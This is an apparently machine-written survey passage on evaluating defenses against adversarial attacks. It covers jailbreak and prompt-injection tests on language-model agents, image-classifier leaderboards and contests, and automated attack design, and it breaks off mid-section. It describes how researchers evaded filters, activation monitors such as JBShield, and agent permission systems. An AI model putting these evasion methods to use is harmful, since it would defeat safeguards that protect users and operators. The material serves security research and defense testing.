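An attacker can type anything into a chatbot, whereas changes to a film review meant to fool a classifier have to preserve the review's meaning. In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to break its developer's rules, such as a rule against explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from the user's task. If the model is an agent with tools, it may then leak a file or send money to the attacker.

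### What changes with language models

PGD changes an input in many small steps. Text can't be changed this way, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attacker can only replace one token with another. The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest replacements and then tries a large number of them. Nasr and colleagues point out that GCG makes 256,000 queries to optimize 20 tokens. They consider such attacks unreliable and recommend attacks that write and revise whole passages, which language models can do.

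Skilled people are also stronger attackers against language models than against image classifiers. PGD picks pixel changes far better than any person could, but public prompt-attack contests have shown that experts regularly find jailbreaks that algorithms miss.

A successful jailbreak is also harder to define than a successful attack on an image classifier. An image's label is right or wrong, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgment, and researchers usually use another language model to do it. Tests of prompt injection can often use a simpler check, such as whether the agent sent the email the attacker asked for.

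The number of attempts also changes the result. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) describes three quantities that papers call the attack success rate: the average over all attempts, the share of harmful requests for which any attempt works, and the share for which any variant of the attack works. In the paper's tests, Vicuna, an older open-weight chatbot, complied at least once with 58% of undisguised harmful requests when each was tried five times, and with 98% when each was tried 80 times.

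Defenses fall into groups according to how they act:

| How the defense acts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO |
| Filters inputs or outputs with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Runs a hidden test that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |
| Compares answers to randomly altered copies of the prompt | SmoothLLM |
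| Checks the model's internal activations | JBShield |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Limits what an agent may do | CaMeL, Progent |

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of these defenses, all except SmoothLLM, JBShield and the two that limit an agent's actions. Each attack repeats the same loop:

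1. Propose candidate texts.
2. Score them by running the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or the attacker, and start again.

The group used four kinds of attacker. The gradient attacker was GCG, which they ran only against RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training, which was given the methods section of each defense's paper. It made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per test case, and training made it more likely to repeat what had worked. The search attacker used one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to rate them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

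Two of the defenses only add instructions. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works on a user's task while reading planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as about 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time.

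Those headline figures depend on the model behind the defense. The table shows attack success on AgentDojo with two models, and how many ordinary tasks the first model completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
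| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defense, so any defense would have scored perfectly. The 1% for Spotlighting came from combining it with MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, which on its own had let through only 5% of the fixed attacks. The search attack succeeded 99% of the time against the combination.

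Spotlighting seemed to help GPT-5 Mini against the search attack. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would overcome the defense, but they did not test this. They also write that all the filters badly reduce usefulness, which is true of PIGuard and Protect AI but not of PromptGuard. PromptGuard lowered Gemini's usefulness by only two points, though it also barely reduced attack success.

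The remaining defenses did no better. Against RPO, which optimizes a protective prompt, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time and GCG 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The search attacker succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with the 2% originally reported. The last three defenses train models on attacks prepared in advance, and Nasr and colleagues compare the result to adversarial training with weak attacks on images.

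Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and flags the input if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with access to its paper and code.

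The human attackers beat every challenge in the contest. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a search whose results vary a lot. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

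The share of submissions that succeeded would have been a misleading measure of these defenses. For GPT-5 protected by the Protect AI filter, that share rounded to 0.0%, although someone eventually bypassed the defense.

### Does the attacker's budget matter?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computation, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. An operator could object that real attackers pay for queries and risk a ban. Luo and Han take this view and cap their attacks at 5 to 80 attempts per request, depending on the type of attack.

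The objection is reasonable but gives these defenses little support, because successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed only 13 to 46 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. A stronger objection is that the search attack had access to each filter's confidence score, which an operator can hide. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox may also get only one try, although they can often practice on their own account first.

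A better way to account for an attacker's effort is to report success rates at several numbers of attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. Adaptive injections against it in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others. Such a model gives operators real protection if they can stop an attacker after a few attempts, but much less if they allow unlimited retries.

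### SmoothLLM and stacked safeguards

GCG produces strings that look like gibberish and often stop working if a few characters change. SmoothLLM, a defense by Robey and colleagues, takes advantage of this. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If the model refuses most of the copies, SmoothLLM returns a refusal. Otherwise, it returns one of the answers that wasn't a refusal.

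*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested this method and six other safeguards on Vicuna with 100 harmful requests, using a fixed gibberish suffix and two adaptive attacks. One adaptive attack was a genetic search that recombined ready-made sentences, with a median of 720 trials per request. In the other, a language model rewrote the request after seeing each answer, with a median of 24. The table gives attack success for five of the safeguards. The other two made no real difference to any of the attacks.

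| Safeguard | Fixed suffix | Genetic search | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| SmoothLLM's method | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Probe of a middle layer | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model that classifies prompts and answers | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The best safeguard depends on which of the two adaptive attacks is used. A tester who ran only the genetic search would choose the guard model and see no benefit from the system prompt. But the system prompt works best against the rewriting attack, and the guard model helps little there.

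SmoothLLM's method also seemed to make Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily, easier to attack. The genetic search succeeded on 15% of requests without the defense and 50% with it. The search against the defense averaged its score over the altered copies, much as EOT averages over random draws, and this produced stronger prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave those prompts to the undefended model, 42% worked. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from a weak attack on the undefended model. The remaining gap, between 42% and 53%, could be due to chance.

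Companies often stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 10%, both fail on 1% of prompts when their failures are independent and on 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

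Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests got through. The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, were 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a similar correlation, 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The experiment therefore could not show that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond these differences in difficulty between requests.

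Testing the safeguards separately also made the stack look better than it was. When the researchers attacked the six safeguards other than the guard model one at a time, 47% of requests got past every one of them. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through, not much better than the 65% that got past the best of them alone. Adding the guard model lowered the share from 57% to 2%, but the guard model alone had let through only 3%.

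The full stack of seven also refused 83% of the harmless requests in one test set, compared with 26% for the guard model alone and 8% for Vicuna without safeguards. It answered only two of the 400 harmless requests in a second set. Both sets contain requests that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

### When the judge is wrong

All the jailbreak figures above depend on judges that make mistakes. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had their judge assess identical answers repeatedly, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of pairs. The judge, itself a model with safety training, also refused to assess 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second judge counted 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have underestimated success against most of the safeguards by seven to nine points.

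One of the researchers then rated 618 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and found 494 successful attacks, compared with the automatic judges' 402. On most of these answers, the first judge had refused or contradicted itself, so the error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could change the ranking of safeguards that score within a few points of each other.

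Judges can also overrate attacks, especially when the attack uses the judge's score as its objective. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, their reinforcement-learning attack raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defense, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Testers should also use different judges for the search and the final result, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, and have people check a sample of the failures as well as the successes.

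### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Some defenses check a model's internal activations for signs of an attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe of a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts generated by a genetic search.

JBShield is a more elaborate defense of this kind. It computes one score for how harmful a prompt looks to the model and another for how much it resembles a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are high. Its designers reported a 0% success rate for an adaptive version of GCG. But an attacker needs to lower only one of the scores. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built attacks around this weakness, using Llama 3 8B and 600 optimization steps per request.

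The first attack only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and JBShield caught nearly all of the resulting prompts. Adding a term to the attack that lowered the harmfulness score raised its success rate to 53.4%. JBShield flags a prompt only if both the harmfulness and jailbreak scores are high, so lowering the first was enough to avoid detection even though the second stayed high every time. Against the full system, which also adjusts the model's activations to restore refusals, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

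The 53.4% success rate is based on only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search produced a candidate. A simpler attack that only lowered the harmfulness score succeeded on 50% of 94 candidates. Both attacks therefore succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, although Derya and Sunar present the combined attack as the stronger one.

They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It takes 15 measurements of the model's tendency to refuse, at several layers and positions in the prompt, and flags combinations that are unusual for both harmless and plainly harmful prompts. An attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping all 15 measurements looking normal. The best attack they designed against RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

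This is some evidence that a defense can make attacks considerably harder. But RTV's designers ran the test themselves on one model, as JBShield's designers had done, and Derya and Sunar cite earlier work that broke similar detectors of unusual activations. An independent attack on RTV would provide much better evidence than the 7% figure.

### Injections that an agent sees

Web agents can also read planted instructions from a screenshot. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put pop-ups on copies of ten websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary sign-in or security notices, and nothing in the picture showed that the button led to the attacker's page. The adaptive attacker could revise the pop-up using the defense's feedback, with at most ten tries per page. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times,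 so a lucky try during the search would not count as a success.

Adapted pop-ups succeeded an average of 92% of the time, both across 10 defense setups for agents that see only screenshots and across 11 setups for agents that also read the page's code. Most of this success didn't depend on adapting to the defense, because the original pop-ups already worked at least 87% of the time against most setups. Adapting mattered where a defense had seemed to help. Against SnapGuard, which inspects the screenshot, it raised attack success from 24% to 78% for screenshot-only agents and from 16% to 81% for agents that also read the code.

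Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. Attack success fell to 0%, but the detector flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. They seem to have measured the 0% on the original pop-ups, so an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector might still evade it.

### Limiting what an agent may do

A different approach is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage. If the user wants a summary of a web page, the agent doesn't need permission to send email. A program outside the model can then block every email, however persuasive the planted text is.

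CaMeL, for example, plans the agent's steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses of this kind because their attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks, and suggest testing them on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

Progent checks each action against a list of permitted tools and inputs. A language model writes the list and can extend it as the agent works, so an attacker can target that model. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that presented the malicious action as a necessary part of the task, so that the model would permit it. They tested it on three groups of AgentDojo tasks with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged the results of three runs.

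| Task group | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. It did worse on average than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording was less persuasive to the agent. An attacker who picked the better attack for each task group would average a 4.8% success rate. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds tools of this kind, say that one handwritten attack on one weak model does not establish that the defense is robust. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to about 26%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

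*APEX* (2026) fixes an agent's permissions before the agent reads any untrusted text. These permissions include where each detail, such as a recipient's address, may come from. In its designers' tests, none of three adaptive attacks succeeded. On a benchmark that puts attacker-controlled tools beside legitimate ones, the adaptive attack raised the attack success rate against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%. The attacks came from other papers and were adapted to particular types of tool rather than to the rules of *APEX*, so the zero success rates are weaker evidence of its security than they appear.

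There is still a better case for restricting an agent's actions than for trying to recognize malicious text, because an attacker then has to find a harmful action that the rules allow and can't rely on wording alone. But some tasks leave little that can be restricted. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do items in an email, whoever wrote the email decides what the agent does. Asking the user to approve each step helps only while the user reads the requests carefully. Limits on actions also don't help when the harm is in the text the model writes, as with a misleading summary or a harmful answer to a jailbreak.

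## Leaderboards and open competitions

In most of the tests described so far, either a defense's designers or one group of critics carried out the attacks. A leaderboard runs the same attacks on every entry so that readers can compare the results, and an open competition lets anyone attack the defenses.

### How RobustBench works

RobustBench, introduced by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), is the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. By then, researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and readers often could not tell which defenses worked.

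The leaderboard uses a white-box threat model. The l-infinity limit on changes to an image is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 also has a table for l2 changes up to 0.5. Separate tables cover common corruptions such as fog and blur. Because corruptions involve no attacker, these tables report average accuracy instead of worst-case accuracy.

Three kinds of defense can't enter:

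- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient-free attacks on them are weaker, and BPDA needs a stand-in chosen for each defense.
- **Models with randomness.** EOT is not always enough, and the same picture can get different labels on different runs.
- **Models that run an optimization loop on each input.** Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

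These rules exclude thermometer encoding, BaRT and DiffPure, but also randomized smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable scores to a list open to every defense, and promised to relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard attack for the excluded ones. The rules were still in place in May 2026.

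To enter, designers must have a public paper and share the trained model with the organizers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Each entry gets two scores, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. The second score decides the ranking. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit the result through a form in the project's code repository.

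AutoAttack also prints a warning if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The organizers added this check because of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that AutoAttack had left with 18.50% accuracy. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered that to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on another model with the same defense reduced accuracy to an even lower level.

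### The best results in 2026

The table shows the best corrected scores among papers published by each date. The scores come from the CIFAR pages of RobustBench in April 2026 and from the tables that Croce and colleagues distributed with their software in May 2026.

| Test | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 65.87% | 66.56% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 80.53% | 82.32% | 84.97% |
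| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 36.88% | 36.88% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 38.14% | 38.14% | 59.68% |

ImageNet improved most. Its best entry from 2020 was a convolutional network, and the current leader is a large vision transformer.

The leading CIFAR-10 model still comes from adversarial training with PGD. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe training it on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of real training images in the dataset. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and they estimate that matching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰, a billion times as many.

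A score of 100% is not a sensible goal on this benchmark, because humans score only about 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that roughly 10% of the pictures AutoAttack produced against their model no longer matched their original labels. The benchmark still counts those labels as correct, on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer, so a model loses points on those pictures when it gives the same answer as people.

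The leaderboard is also incomplete. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained an ImageNet model on a web dataset of more than a billion images. Their code repository lists its robust accuracy as 71.0%, 11 points above the best entry in the table, but the model does not appear there. The CIFAR-10 page had no entry newer than 2024.

A buyer should also consider a model's accuracy on unmodified pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench models with normally trained ones. On CIFAR-10, where figures exist for exactly the same architecture, the robust models are on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on such pictures. On ImageNet the gap is 8.5 points.

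### Entries that later attacks lowered

Four entries in the CIFAR tables add a component to a model that was already on the leaderboard and later lost more than two points to another attack:

| Added component | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson's model | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a second model | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
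| MeanSparse, on a third model | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Every addition seemed to raise robust accuracy by one to five points under AutoAttack, but after the corrections, every combined model scored lower than the model it was built on.

Both corrections used existing kinds of attack. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which flattens the gradient there, and APGD with BPDA gets around this. The neural ODE, a layer that solves a differential equation, lost seven points when someone also tested it on adversarial examples computed on the original model. Anyone who extends an existing classifier can run that test in an afternoon.

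The automatic warning caught only some of these problems. RobustBench marks the scores of the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All as potentially unreliable, but not those of MeanSparse. Readers can also take a score from the wrong column of the leaderboard. For example, Bunzel's July 2026 paper still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28%.

Outside attacks have barely lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained models. The largest drop on the two CIFAR pages was 0.13 points, which supports using AutoAttack for such models. For any single entry, though, two identical scores may only mean that nobody has submitted another attack.

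### Scores that only look comparable

AutoAttack is very good at exposing careless claims of robustness. The leaderboard lists a defense from ICLR 2020 at 0.26% robust accuracy and another from a leading 2019 vision conference at 0.28%.

But designers know AutoAttack's four attacks in advance. A team that tries twenty versions of a defense and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may, without intending to cheat, be selecting for whatever makes those attacks fail. Some defenses, such as the dummy-class defense, also happen to fall outside what AutoAttack was built to test.

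Some authors also shorten AutoAttack. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% on CIFAR-10 for an add-on to Bartoldson's model, which would be a record. The evaluation used 25% of the test images, ran 40 attack steps instead of 100, and left out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Wang had only one graphics card and acknowledges that the scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

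With 2,500 pictures, chance can move such a score by about 1.7 points in either direction. Wang argues that comparisons remain fair because the original models got the same shortened test. That is true only if a longer attack would lower both scores equally, and the corrections to MeanSparse and the neural ODE suggest that models with added components often lose more. Wang did take care to attack the add-on through two substitute models and to run Square Attack on the add-on itself. But the add-on compares each picture with averages computed partly from the other pictures in the same batch, so a picture's label can depend on those other pictures, which a standard evaluation doesn't take into account.

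Scores for randomized defenses are hard to compare on a leaderboard. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. They used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws, and they warn against comparing the result directly with RobustBench. They compare it instead with DiffPure's 71.29% under the same kind of test, but DiffPure is a poor baseline because stronger attacks have since reduced its accuracy to below 50%.

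Even an accurate score is weak evidence of how a model classifies pictures outside the norm ball. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other models from RobustBench gave the same answer as a person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

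### Image contests

In 2017, Mądry's group challenged others to attack its MNIST model, and it soon did the same for a CIFAR-10 model. The group published the training code but at first kept the weights secret, so entrants had to compute their adversarial examples on other models. It later released the weights and started a leaderboard for white-box attacks, with a place on it as the main reward.

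The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell by a few points and then barely changed. When Croce and colleagues checked the leaderboard, the best attack led the second by only 0.03 points, and the second led the third by 0.04. Many people using different methods had reached almost the same figure, which is much better evidence of robustness than one team's failure to break a defense. Croce and colleagues warn, however, that some attacks may be overfitted to this model because researchers have tested attacks on it so often.

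Google Brain ran a much larger contest at NIPS 2017, the conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks. Each attack program altered the same set of ImageNet-like pictures, changing each pixel by no more than a limit set between 4/255 and 16/255, and each defense then labeled the results. Defenses earned points for every correct label, so weak attacks counted as much as strong ones. Attackers could not see the defenses they faced.

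A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. Its defense, a network that removes adversarial noise, got about 95% of the labels right, and the runner-up, which used random resizing and padding, got about 92%. Within a year, white-box attacks had reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. The contest had measured resistance to attackers who didn't know the defense, but many readers took the result as evidence of stronger robustness than that. Researchers still use the winning attack to make adversarial examples that transfer between models. It carries part of each step over into the next, as the later attack APGD also does.

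Croce and colleagues point out another weakness of this contest and its 2018 successor. Both had a deadline, so they could identify only the best defenses of the time.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed stricter rules. A model has to tell birds from bicycles and may decline to answer. The attacker may submit any picture whose content human judges agree on, and one confident mistake breaks the defense. This is much closer to a real security claim than an average over attacks. The prize contest was to open only after defenses had beaten a warm-up round of fixed attacks. The organizers discussed some of the restrictions on entries that RobustBench later adopted, and gave an example of a trivial defense that could beat the gradient attacks and some of the black-box ones.

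### Malware contests

A 2019 contest gave entrants 50 malicious Windows programs and full access to three detectors. Entrants had to alter every program so that it evaded all three, and a sandbox checked that the altered programs still behaved as before. In 2020, Microsoft and its partners added a defense track. Teams first submitted detectors, which had to keep false alarms low, and attackers then had to evade them using only queries.

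Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues evaded every detector in both years. Their basic method was to hide the original program inside a new one that unpacks and runs it, which required no gradients. In 2020, the detectors they evaded included PEberus, by Quiring and colleagues, which won the defense track. A system can therefore win a defense contest merely by failing less often than its rivals.

### Prompt-attack contests

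Language models have made contests much easier to enter, because anyone who can write can take part. In the HackAPrompt contest (Schulhoff et al., 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*), about 2,800 people competed for roughly $35,000 in prizes. They had to make a model print a set phrase despite its instructions, across ten levels of increasing difficulty. They submitted more than 600,000 prompts and solved every level except the last, which accepted only emoji.

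Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which began in December 2024 with $10,000 in prizes, tested defenses against prompt injection. Entrants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message on the attacker's behalf. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) collected 208,095 different attacks from 839 people. For each attempt, the organizers recorded whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the defense detected it, and whether the assistant sent the right content to the right address. This design is useful to any tester, because an email that the assistant never retrieved does not test the defense.

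The security company Gray Swan runs the largest contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one with 22 AI agents, 44 scenarios and more than $170,000 in prizes. Only about 3% of the entrants' 1.8 million attempts succeeded (over 60,000), but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much safer.

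Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe a later Gray Swan contest on planted instructions, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When nobody wins the prize

If each competent entrant has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in a defense, there is a 60% chance that ten entrants working independently will all miss it, and a 0.6% chance that 100 will. But entrants who all run the same attack library are not independent, and a hundred of them may be little more likely to find the flaw than one. The number of registered participants is therefore less informative than how many people made a serious attempt and how varied their methods were.

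The prize affects who tries to break a defense. A specialist with a 5% chance of winning $10,000 can expect an average of $500 for what may be weeks of work, while a criminal who finds the same flaw in a bank's system could earn far more. With no prize, few people may bother. RobustML, an earlier website, listed defenses and relied on volunteers to attack them, but Croce and colleagues found that volunteers did so too rarely to keep the list useful.

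Results can also depend on which version of a system is tested, as Anthropic's tests of its jailbreak filters show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week. Four of 339 participants passed all eight levels, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

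A challenge is more informative when attackers can partly succeed. Successive attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 model until new ones lowered it by only hundredths of a point, which showed that progress had stalled. HackAPrompt's last level could only be solved or unsolved, so the result doesn't show how close the entrants came to a solution.

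## Automating the design of attacks

In 2020, after breaking thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. If they were right, the number of thorough tests depends on how many experts are willing to run them. Researchers have since automated more and more of the work, first by searching over known attack components and later by having language models write the attack code.

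### Searching over known parts

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, started from the observation that most adaptive attacks combine the same few parts. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches over three kinds of choice:

- the attack algorithm and its settings, with eight algorithms to pick from, including PGD, APGD, NES and Square Attack, and options such as EOT and random restarts;
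- changes that make the network easier to attack, either deleting a layer or applying BPDA with one of three stand-ins;
- the loss, such as cross-entropy, DLR or matching the logits of a clean picture.

The altered network only helps to compute adversarial examples. The tool then checks each one on the real defense. The search works as follows:

1. Run APGD with each possible change to the network, and keep the change that helps most.
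2. Try 64 attacks on 100 pictures, using the results so far to choose the next settings.
3. Run the best 16 on 200 pictures and the best four of those on 400, and keep the winner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the pictures that survived, until there are three attacks to run in sequence.

Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defenses, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack so that it could run on all of them. The tool lowered robust accuracy by at least three points more than AutoAttack did on ten defenses and gave similar results on the other 14. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

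| Defense | AutoAttack | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Five adversarially trained models from RobustBench | 57.14% to 62.80% | within 0.1 points of AutoAttack |
| Random rotation added to one of those models | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Classifier with a detector, three attacks in sequence | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| The same, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, usual time limit | 64.91% | 63.56% |
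| The same, 30 seconds per picture for each attack | 64.91% | 17.70% |

Automated tests can make a defense look more robust than it is, as the last two rows show. A tester who stopped at the usual limit of at most three seconds per picture for each attack would have overstated the defense's robust accuracy by about 46 percentage points.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the search could succeed without a component already known to work. They removed NES, which Tramèr and colleagues had used to break k-Winners-Take-All, from the library. The search found another attack that worked almost as well, reducing accuracy to 2.31%. But Yao and colleagues accept that their library will always be incomplete and that inventing new kinds of attack still takes an expert.

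### AutoAdvExBench

A language model can read a defense's code and write new attack code, so it isn't limited to a fixed library of attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works on image defenses. Carlini and colleagues filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 1,652 that might propose a defense, and then to 211 that certainly did, had public code and differed enough from each other. They got the code for 46 of these papers to run, which gave them 51 defense implementations because some papers propose several defenses or have several implementations. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, which are simple rewrites of published ones meant as exercises.

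The agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered pictures within the usual limits. It breaks a defense if accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half of the accuracy on clean ones. In the March 2025 version, the agent worked through four steps. The counts are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the 51 real defenses.

| Step | Real defenses that passed |
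|---|---|
| Run the defense as a function from pictures to class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Find some adversarial examples with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Extend this to a full iterative attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures happened at the first step, before any attack began. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. These failures don't show how robust the defenses are. Other failures were closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. In one case, the agent got around a non-differentiable step by making up a gradient unrelated to the defense. When an iterative attack stalled on obfuscated gradients, the agent never found a fix. Even giving the models a published attack on the same defense didn't help significantly.

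In the final version, presented in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher scores from newer models and from several agents combined:

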